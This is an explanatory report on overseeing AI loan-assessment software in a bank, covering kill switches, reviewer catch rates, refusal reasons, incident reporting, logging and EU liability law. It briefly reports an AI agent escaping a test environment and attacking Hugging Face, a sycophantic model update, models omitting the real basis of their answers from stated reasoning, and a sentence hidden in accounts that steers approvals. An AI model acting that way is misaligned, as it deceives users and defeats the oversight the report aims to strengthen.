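The bank can best protect itself by being able to cancel the agent's access to its mail server and customer files without waiting for the software company. The agent handles about 330 applications a day. If it works around the clock, it would handle about seven more if the bank took half an hour to cut its access, compared with 55 if the supplier took four hours to respond. The Board's draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier, which would also let the bank cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

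The agent must not be able to reach the switch. The Express Tribune mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Many banks apparently have no kill switch for their AI models. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) cites a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has something to gain from the finding. But even half of 72% would be worrying.

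The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association of large financial firms, said in its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft that having staff take over after a stop may be unrealistic for high-volume automation, because firms don't keep the staff in reserve. It said its members' exit plans rely instead on other suppliers and portable data. That's a fair point about a long interruption, but the bank can't bring in another supplier the same afternoon something goes wrong. A partial stop would help more. If the fault affects only self-employed applicants, who are 5% of the total, the bank could send those 500 applications a month to staff and keep the rest automated.

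### Reviewers at the supplier

People at the supplier also review a model before an update goes out. Before buying, the bank should ask who can block a release and what happens when a tester objects.

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model too flattering, shows why the second question matters. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the automated tests and a small user trial looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such concerns as a reason to hold back a release.

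Even a careful developer won't read loan applications before each model update. The developer's reviewers might notice that the model has become too agreeable, but they have no reason to check whether it now misjudges seasonal income.

### How often people catch AI's mistakes

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI at the task and to worsen it otherwise.

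The models in those experiments are now very old, but the results are still relevant. They depend on whether people can tell when to trust the machine, and a better model doesn't automatically make this easier.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but it raises doubts about Article 14, because the Act relies partly on awareness of automation bias and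 these doctors had more training than most loan officers will get.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, including bank staff, made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is unsurprising, because a reviewer usually can't tell from a single refusal whether it was unfair.

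People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. A loan officer whose software is wrong 2% of the time is much closer to the second situation. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this kind of complacency.

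Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. According to DIGIT, the Financial Stability Board's final report lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. To keep its officers in practice, a bank could have them assess a few dozen applications a month without the software, which would also give it a benchmark.

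Screen design can help reviewers avoid relying too much on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared simple explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs that made people think first reduced overreliance more, but people liked them least. In the loan software, the officer could enter the carpenter's income before the model's figure appears, though she would probably find this irritating within a few weeks.

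### What 833 hours of review achieve

Suppose the officers spend five minutes on each of the month's 10,000 recommendations. That takes about 833 hours, the full-time work of roughly six people. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 200 errors. If the officers catch 70% of them, they correct 140 and miss 60, so each correction takes about six hours of review.

Officers also sometimes overturn correct recommendations. If they overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors, and the total after review is 158 instead of 60. If they overturn more than about 1.4%, the bank has more errors than it would have had without review.

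The bank might do nearly as well by concentrating on the doubtful cases. Suppose it can pick out 3,000 applications that contain 80% of the errors, and gives the officers ten minutes for each, or 500 hours in total. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 85%, they find 136 of the 160 errors in this group, leaving 64 errors across all the applications. The bank saves 333 hours and misses four more errors. It should still review a random sample of the other 7,000 applications, because a supplier's update could cause more errors there.

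The MASAI trial in Sweden offers evidence for this approach. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI first scored the scans for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the others, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that cancers discovered between screenings, some of which screening had missed, were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

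The bank can't assume that its own software will sort applications this well. Lenders also don't usually discover their wrongful refusals, whereas the Swedish hospitals could expect most missed cancers to be diagnosed eventually.

To pick the right 3,000 applications, the bank needs to know where the software tends to fail, and the suppliers have some of that information.

### Extra reviewers without extra evidence

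When a supplier won't provide evidence, firms often add more human review as a compensating control. Many firms have such gaps in evidence. In the IIF's 2025 survey, 58% of financial firms required the same validation for outside models as for their own. In the 2026 results, more than half still can't carry out equal validation, and most report limited access to training data and little insight into updates.

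Suppose the bank has a second officer check everything the first one has approved. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the second catches 70% of the remaining 60 errors and 18 get through. But the first officer may have missed those 60 because nothing on her screen showed a problem. If so, the second officer, who sees the same screen, misses them too, and the bank still has 60 errors after paying for almost 1,700 hours of review.

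Extra review works when the reviewer has something to compare the output with. An officer who has the payslip can find a misread income even if no supplier mentioned problems with merged cells. But checking applications one at a time won't show her a bias against the self-employed, even if several colleagues check each one again. The staff who approved the drug company's misclassified packaging incidents had the same problem.

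In a hospital, whether human review catches an AI error can depend on who does the review. If AI drafts a note that lists an allergy the patient never mentioned, the doctor who took the history may notice. A colleague who reviews the note the next day can't detect the error without a recording or an earlier record to check.

Before relying on extra review, the bank should write down, for each missing piece of evidence, what a reviewer would see if something went wrong. If the bank doesn't know how well the model reads scanned tables, the reviewer would see a difference between the scan and the model's figure. If it doesn't know when the supplier changes the model, the reviewer may see nothing wrong in a single case, so the bank should spend the money on repeated tests instead.

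### Software that checks software

The IIF wants more of this work to be automated. It asked the Financial Stability Board to rename its tenth practice to "human accountability and effective oversight", because it fears that the word "human" will lead firms to do low-value checks. The IIF says that validation agents, language models that judge other models' answers, and comparisons with alternative models could be sufficient, particularly for lower-risk uses. Humans would remain responsible for the result. In the IIF's latest survey, 81% of financial firms already used AI to automate or support their governance of AI models.

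The IIF says AI may prove better than people at oversight tasks where important events are far apart. Its members would save money by using AI for this work, but the argument has merit. It fits what Wolfe and colleagues found about rare targets, and a program checks the ten-thousandth application the same way as the first. Under the Board's draft, machines may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but the firm and its people stay accountable. The Board kept the name "Human oversight" in the final practices, according to DIGIT's list.

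A checker may share the model's mistakes and confirm a wrong income. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

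Suppose a checker would catch 70% of the 200 errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the loan software's. If it shares half of those errors, it catches only 70 of the other 100, and 130 get through instead of 60. The bank might not know about the overlap, because a checking product from another vendor may call the same developer's model. The bank should ask both vendors which model they use.

An ordinary program can check some things better than a second language model can. It could add up the deposits in the carpenter's bank statements and send the application to an officer if the total differs from the model's figure by more than 10%. Such a program is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. A second language model is more useful for judging text, such as whether the recommendation follows the policy passage, though humans should preferably check a sample too.

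### Measuring the reviewers

Airports test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The bank could test its officers in a similar way. Each month it could mix 100 wrong recommendations, modelled on mistakes the software has made, into their work and count how many they catch.

If the officers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. That is precise enough to judge the team, but the test can't reliably judge individuals. With eight officers, each sees about 12 planted errors, and one who catches eight of them could have a true rate anywhere from 39% to 86%. The test may also slightly overstate the catch rate, because planting errors makes them more common than usual.

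The bank can submit invented applications by itself, but it will need the software company's help to plant a wrong recommendation, because the product has to display something the model didn't produce. The contract should allow for this, and for removing the planted cases before they reach a real applicant or the bank's statistics.

Override rates take no extra effort to collect, but they're easy to misread. At the bank's assumed error and catch rates, officers should overturn at least 140 recommendations a month. If they overturn only ten, they may be approving recommendations without looking, or the software may be much better than the bank thought. Planted errors help tell these explanations apart, since an officer who rarely overrides but catches 80% of the planted errors is evidently paying attention. The Board's draft recommends investigating both reviewers who nearly always approve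 and those who override so often that something must be wrong with the system.

Senior staff should also recheck some of the recommendations that officers accepted. If 60 errors get through each month, a random sample of 300 accepted recommendations will contain about two of them. The bank would need to combine several months of samples to get a reliable figure, but it can learn a lot from the individual cases.

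A sudden change in the number of overrides can also be the first sign that a supplier has changed something. If officers normally overturn 180 recommendations a month but overturn 90 in the first week of March, the bank should run its saved test applications before asking the officers what they're doing differently.

The Board suggests that people who didn't help design the system should monitor it, and that firms should reward the quality of oversight decisions. A bank that pays its officers by the number of applications they clear is rewarding volume rather than quality. The draft also recommends setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, if officers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors, the bank could stop automatic approvals above €5,000 until it has cut their caseload and the catch rate has recovered.

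## What customers, regulators and suppliers must be told

A bank's loan officers will miss some of the errors its lending software makes, so the bank needs customers, regulators and suppliers to help find and fix the rest. A loan applicant may notice that the bank used the wrong income, but only if the bank tells him which income it used. A regulator can step in if somebody reports the fault, and the model developer can fix it if somebody describes it well enough to reproduce.

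### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists the article's four duties, which cover AI that interacts with people, AI-generated content, systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes and some published text. None requires a bank to tell loan applicants that software assessed them.

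The duties cover the loan agent that emails the carpenter for a bank statement. The software company must design the agent so that he learns he is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The email's text also needs a machine-readable mark. The law firm COBALT explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add one. The carpenter can't see this mark, so a plain sentence at the top of the email disclosing the use of AI will help him more.

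From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require the bank to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. This duty covers uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit and emergency triage, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Article 26 will therefore require a hospital to tell a patient that AI helped decide her place in the emergency queue, but not that a sepsis alarm is scoring her on the ward. Eglovitch (2026) points out in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* that makers of healthcare products may still have duties under Article 50. A chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms is a likely example.

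Since January 2025, California has required hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a person. This requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption encourages hospitals to check messages, but it assumes that the checks work, and the trial of doctors who received faulty advice from ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that.

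A bank could satisfy a notice rule by printing "We may use AI" at the bottom of every letter, but this would tell customers little. A more useful notice would tell a customer that software read their accounts and recommended a decision, and give them a phone number. A bad standard notice can also become expensive. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

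### Reasons for a refusal

The Financial Stability Board reports that banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for back-office work, partly because they find AI hard to explain. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has to explain the results to the people it refuses.

Article 86 of the AI Act will let the carpenter ask the bank to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. He can ask only if the decision affects him legally or in a similarly serious way and he considers it harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, explains that the bank has to answer him even if a loan officer took part in the decision. The software company only has to give the bank the information needed for an explanation.

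The guide gives August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The 2026 amendment didn't change that date, but it postponed the rules that classify loan software as high-risk, which now start in December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today therefore probably can't use Article 86 yet.

He may already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, if the software in effect made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling could apply to a bank whose officers accept nearly every recommendation. In 2025, the Court added in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula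 is not enough.

US law is more specific about credit refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants the principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them, usually within 30 days of a complete application. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, quotes the rule that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the official commentary, as quoted by the credit-reporting trade association CDIA, the lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

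The CFPB issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The second, in 2023, warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

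Some lawyers had objected to the second circular from the start, including Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), who argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that it created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. But a circular only gives the bureau's reading of the law, so the withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender can now argue more freely about how detailed its reasons must be, but it still has to give the real ones. It also can't blame its vendor, as a law firm emphasised in a 2022 note on JD Supra.

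### How a true statement becomes a false reason

Suppose the loan software calls the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the carpenter's accounts and the lending policy, and returns "refuse". In the second, it receives the accounts, the word "refuse" and an instruction to write a reason a customer will understand. It writes, "Your income fell by 40% in the second year."

In the first call, the model refused the carpenter because it misclassified his trade as property development, which the bank's policy excludes. His income had fallen by 40%, but the model would have refused him whatever he earned. The second call didn't include the policy, so the model gave the fall in income as the most plausible explanation it could find in the accounts. The carpenter spends a year rebuilding his income, applies again and is refused again.

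Asking for the decision and the reason in one call helps, but the reason can still be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the bank would have to test this on its own product.

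The bank could take 200 refused applications where a fall in income was the only stated reason, edit the accounts so that income stays level, and rerun them. If the stated reason was the real one, most should now be approved. If 70 are still refused, about 35% of the refusal letters left out something important or were wrong. The bank should also rerun the unedited applications for comparison.

A better design uses the model only to read the figures from the accounts. An ordinary formula then makes the recommendation and records which factors counted most against the applicant, and the letter lists those factors as the reasons. The model could still misread a figure, so the letter should include the figures too. If it reads "We used a monthly income of €1,900" and the carpenter earned €2,900, he can quickly find the mistake.

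The loan officer also needs to be able to change the reason given in the letter. If she refuses an applicant because of an unpaid tax bill but the letter automatically prints the software's reason, the applicant gets a false explanation of her decision.

### A route to a person

When a decision is fully automated and has serious effects, the GDPR generally lets people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. UK law offers similar safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EU countries have had to apply new consumer credit rules since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involved automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear their view and review the decision. These credit rules cover personal borrowing, such as a loan for a new kitchen, but not borrowing for a business.

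The reviewer should start from the original documents, or she might repeat the software's mistake. It also helps if she isn't the officer who refused the application.

Letting applicants ask for a review mostly helps those who ask. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applicants a month, 100 ask for a review, and the bank overturns 40 of those refusals. The other 1,900 refusals probably include wrongful ones too, though the share may be lower because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. The bank could check a random 200 of the 1,900 to estimate that share.

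### Reporting incidents to regulators

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Misreading one payslip is probably not a serious incident, but systematically refusing women on maternity pay could be, because it may breach EU law on sex discrimination.

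The table compares Article 73, as the EU AI Act's *Article 73* page reproduces it, with the main rules for banks and medical devices.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most serious incidents | Provider | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | At once when a link to the AI is reasonably likely, and within 15 days |
| AI Act, death | Provider | The same | At once when it suspects a link, and within 10 days |
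| AI Act, critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Provider | The same | At once, and within 2 days |
| DORA, first notice | Bank or other financial firm | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| DORA, later reports | The same firm | The previous report | 72 hours for the interim report, then one month for the final one |
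| EU medical devices | Manufacturer | The manufacturer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | The manufacturer becomes aware | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent serious harm |
| US medical devices | Hospital | The hospital becomes aware | 10 working days, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also to the FDA |
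| US banks, serious computer incidents | Bank | The bank determines that the incident is serious enough | 36 hours |

These rules leave gaps for AI. DORA covers incidents that compromise the security of computer systems, so the bank may have nothing to report under it if the model misjudges maternity pay while every server is working. The bank may well have to report an outage that stops its lending, and it must also tell customers when a major incident affects their financial interests.

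For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries. The same limit applies to providers of systems on the high-risk list if those providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A bank that built its own loan software might qualify for this limit because of DORA, but an ordinary software company probably wouldn't. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a model developer that sells its own loan software reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority.

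The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. But the model's host or developer could still replace the faulty version the same day. Schnurr notes that Article 73 doesn't oblige other companies in the supply chain to help with the investigation, so any such duty has to come from the agreements under Article 25. The provider should get its suppliers to promise in writing to keep any faulty version available for testing.

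The European Commission has drafted guidance with practical examples and a reporting template for high-risk systems. It opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025 but hadn't published the final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

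### How a warning takes 20 days to arrive

Suppose it is March 2028 and the high-risk rules apply to the loan software. The software company now buys a ready-made payslip reader from another firm, which reaches the model through the host, so three companies stand between the model's developer and the bank. Each contract in the chain allows five days to pass on a known fault, and each party takes all five.

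The developer finds that its model treats maternity pay as a permanent fall in income. Three people on maternity pay apply to the bank every day.

| Day | What happens | Which clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finds the fault | None under Article 73, since the developer isn't the provider of the loan software |
| 5 | The host hears | None |
| 10 | The maker of the payslip reader hears | None |
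| 15 | The software company hears | Probably none, because it knows of a fault but not of anyone harmed |
| 20 | The bank hears and sends these applications to staff | DORA's 24 hours, if this counts as a major incident, which is doubtful |
| 23 | The bank finds 25 wrongful refusals and tells the software company and the authority | Article 73's 15 days |
| 38 | The software company's report is due at the latest | |

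By day 20, another 60 people on maternity pay have applied. Nobody has clearly missed a legal deadline, because the deadlines mostly run from when somebody learns of an incident, not from when they discover the fault behind it. An authority might argue that the software company should have realised on day 15 that people were probably being harmed, which would make its report due on day 30.

If the warning had been about stolen payslips, the bank would have had to act much faster. Suppose it learned of the theft at 10:00 on day 20 and classified it as major at 15:00. Its first notice under DORA would be due by 19:00 that day, almost three weeks after thieves took the payslips.

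### Why contracts set shorter deadlines

The regulated firm often needs its suppliers' answers before it can file a useful report. After its first notice under DORA, the bank has 72 hours to send an interim report. If it takes 24 hours to work out which customers are affected, it has 48 left to get a question to the developer and receive the answer. That takes eight handovers, which leaves six hours for each. If a contract gives a supplier five days to respond, the answer could arrive after the report is due.

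The wording of Article 73 gives both the bank and the software company another reason to want a contract that requires the bank to call the same day. The phrase "where applicable, the deployer" may refer only to a deployer that has to report an incident itself because it can't reach the provider. But an authority could decide that the software company's 15 days begin as soon as the bank knows about the incident. If the bank then waited a week to call, the software company would have only eight days left to report.

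Contracts can also make the notification period start earlier than the law does, at the first reasonable suspicion of a fault. If every company in the example had to pass on a suspected fault within 24 hours, the bank would hear on day 4, after 12 more applications instead of 60. US bank regulators already have a similar rule for outages. A company that provides certain services to banks must tell them as soon as possible about an incident that is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more.

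Very short deadlines produce false alarms, though. If the bank receives 30 urgent notices a month and only two matter, its staff will soon stop reading them carefully. It would be better to reserve the 24-hour deadline for faults that could harm people or expose their data, and to report the rest in a monthly list.

### What the bank should send back

Under Article 26, the bank will also have to pass relevant findings from its monitoring to the provider. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it will have to tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

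An engineer needs more detail than "The software gets payslips wrong." A good report might read: "Between 14 and 18 March, the software read annual income as monthly income on 31 of 52 payslips with merged cells. Ten repeat runs on one of them gave the same error nine times." The report should also identify the model version, the software company's instructions and any policy passages the software retrieved. If the bank doesn't know the model version, it can give the exact time of each request, which the host may be able to match to a version.

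The engineer will then want an example, but a real payslip contains somebody's name, salary and perhaps health insurance. The bank can make an invented payslip with the same layout and check whether the software misreads that too. If it does, the bank can send the invented payslip without exposing anyone's data. Blacking out the name on a real payslip is less reliable because it might remove the cell that caused the error. If only real payslips trigger the fault, the supplier's engineers could examine them on the bank's computers, under a contract that forbids copying.

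One payslip isn't enough to reproduce a pattern of bias. To investigate whether the software treats an ethnic group unfairly, the bank may need data about ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has allowed firms to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but one condition is that no other party may receive or access it. The bank could tell the software company that it refused 31% of one group and 18% of another with similar finances, but not send the records behind those figures. The software company would therefore have to propose fixes for the bank to test.

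If 40 banks use the same software and each reports its failures, each benefits from what the other 39 discover. That gives a bank a reason to do all this work, even if it hesitates to help a supplier that also serves its competitors. Schnurr suggests that suppliers also pass on incidents from other systems that use the same model, and that industry could set up a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Pooling reports would help most with faults that look like bad luck at one bank. For example, if each of the 40 banks sees three odd refusals, the combined 120 are enough to look for a cause.

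### How much to disclose

The reason to tell everyone is that nobody knows in advance who will recognise a fault. For example, a woman on maternity pay might see at once why her recorded income is wrong, even if the developer's engineers have missed the fault after weeks of looking at averages.

Suppliers object that their methods are trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. That seems fair to both sides, though few people will go to court over a €15,000 loan. In most cases the bank can avoid the problem, because the carpenter needs to know which income figure the bank used, and the developer can hardly claim that figure as a trade secret.

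Security is a better reason for delay. If a sentence hidden in a set of accounts makes the model recommend approval, publishing that sentence before there is a fix would invite fraud. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a weakness before they publish it. The bank needs to hear much sooner, so it can send suspicious documents to staff in the meantime. Security doesn't justify hiding the maternity-pay fault, because no applicant could exploit it.

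People also read very little of what companies send them. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. The terms included giving up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. The official commentary on Regulation B similarly suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons for refusing credit is unlikely to help them.

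Half a page is therefore probably better than ten for the carpenter. It should contain the main reason, the figures the bank used and the name of someone who can correct them. He should be able to get the longer explanation if he asks. The regulator and the software company need the longer version from the start, because they have staff whose job is to read it.

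## Records and proof after harm

The bank's half-page letter gives the carpenter the income figure it used. If he disputes the refusal, somebody has to show what the software did on the day of the decision. Suppose that was 10 January 2028 and he complains on 20 March. By then the software company has rewritten its instructions twice and the host has moved the model to newer machines.

### Reconstructing one refusal

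An investigator needs eight records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the form and accounts | Bank | Whether a page was missing |
| Retrieved policy passages | Software company | Whether the software applied a draft policy |
| Standing instructions | Software company | Whether their wording was harsh on sole traders |
| Model version | Software company has the name it asked for; the host knows what ran | Whether a known fault applied |
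| Settings | Software company has those it sent; the host has the rest | Whether chance could have tipped the result |
| Output | Software company, and the bank if it saves a copy | What the model recommended |
| Reviewer's action | Bank | Whether the officer opened the accounts |
| Final decision and letter | Bank | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

The bank is certain to have only three of these. The software company can capture most of the others as they pass through its program, without asking the host for anything. It should save the text of the policy passages rather than a link, because a link would show the policy as it reads in March.

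Somebody then has to match the records with one another. The bank handles about 330 applications a day, so a time stamp alone may fit several. A reference number that follows each application through every system solves this. It costs little to build in before launch, but nobody can add it to old records.

### The logs the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article doesn't list what logs for loan software must contain, so a provider could argue that it doesn't have to save the full text of every message.

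Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control.

The host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan software, so if only the host recorded which machine handled the carpenter's application, none of the three Articles requires anyone to keep that record. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should at least tell the provider whether such logs exist, share the relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk, and give it access to them when the supplier sells a cloud service. Until official guidance or a contract makes these suggestions binding, the software company can only request the logs and information about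 them.

### Why a saved answer beats a second run

Running the carpenter's accounts through the software again wouldn't settle the bank's dispute. The instructions have changed since January, and the model's answers vary even when the instructions stay the same, so a recommendation to approve now wouldn't show what the software recommended then.

The bank should keep both the model's output and a copy of the screen the officer saw, because the software company's program may shorten or reformat the answer before displaying it.

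Reruns still help show whether the refusal was a fluke or a consistent fault. They are most convincing when the bank runs downloaded weights and has kept the old configuration.

The carpenter might reasonably suspect that the bank edited its saved copy. The bank can address this suspicion by computing a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and storing each day's codes with an outside company. A matching code proves that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record was right to begin with.

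### How the evidence disappears

If the host keeps messages for 30 days, as AWS does for some models, its copy of the carpenter's application was gone by 9 February, 40 days before he complained. For other models, AWS keeps nothing. The six-month minimum for the other logs runs out on 10 July, and a complaint that goes through the bank, then an ombudsman and then a court can easily take longer.

Short retention protects people too. The carpenter would probably not want a cloud company to keep his accounts for ten years, and EU data protection law forbids the bank to keep personal data longer than it needs to. But the same law allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims. It also lets the carpenter ask the bank to keep data it would otherwise delete, if he needs it for his own claim. He has to ask before the records are deleted, so the refusal letter should give the deletion date.

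When a complaint arrives, the bank should suspend deletion of the relevant file and tell the software company to do the same. A sensible contract would require the software company to comply within a day and pass the request to the host. The bank could also keep refused applications longer than approved ones, for roughly as long as an applicant can sue.

### What the carpenter would have to prove

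The carpenter generally has to prove that the bank broke a legal duty and that this cost him money. A woman whom the software refused because of maternity pay only has to show facts that suggest sex discrimination. Under EU equality law, the bank then has to prove there was none. This rule doesn't help the carpenter because his occupation isn't a protected characteristic. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but it withdrew them in 2025.

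The EU's rewritten Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), doesn't require a person harmed by a defective product to show that its manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

This does little to help the carpenter. The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so the Directive doesn't cover his refused loan, although he can still use other laws.

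### An injured patient under the new Directive

Suppose a medical device uses a language model to list drug allergies from patients' notes. One patient's notes record a severe reaction to penicillin in 2019, but the device shows "No known allergies". A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends three weeks in intensive care.

The new rules apply to her claim if the maker placed the device on the market after 8 December 2026. The Directive originally read "after 9 December", which would have excluded products launched on the 9th. A correction fixed this, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

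Her country must also have written the Directive into national law, which all 27 member states must do by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Covington (2025), in an article updated on 17 August 2026, lists the same three. Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) with no known public progress. It expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more countries may well have finished by now. If her country misses the deadline, she generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company and has to use the older national rules.

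#### Whom she can sue

The injured person can sue the device maker. She can also sue the model developer as the maker of a component, if the model was defective and made the device defective. If both are liable, she can claim the whole amount from either. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative.

Whether the host is liable is less clear. The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service. A company that runs the model for the device might therefore be liable, while one that only rents out computers probably isn't.

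The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the device's design or in the device maker's instructions. Suppose the device maker's program cut off long notes after 20 pages, so the model never received the penicillin reaction recorded on page 23. A saved copy of the message sent to the model would quickly clear the developer, but without one the two companies could argue about the fault for years.

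A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, which includes updates it has authorised a supplier to make. A device maker that lets a supplier update the model at will therefore bears the risk of every update. It also can't protect itself by warning that the device "may miss allergies", because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

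#### What she has to show

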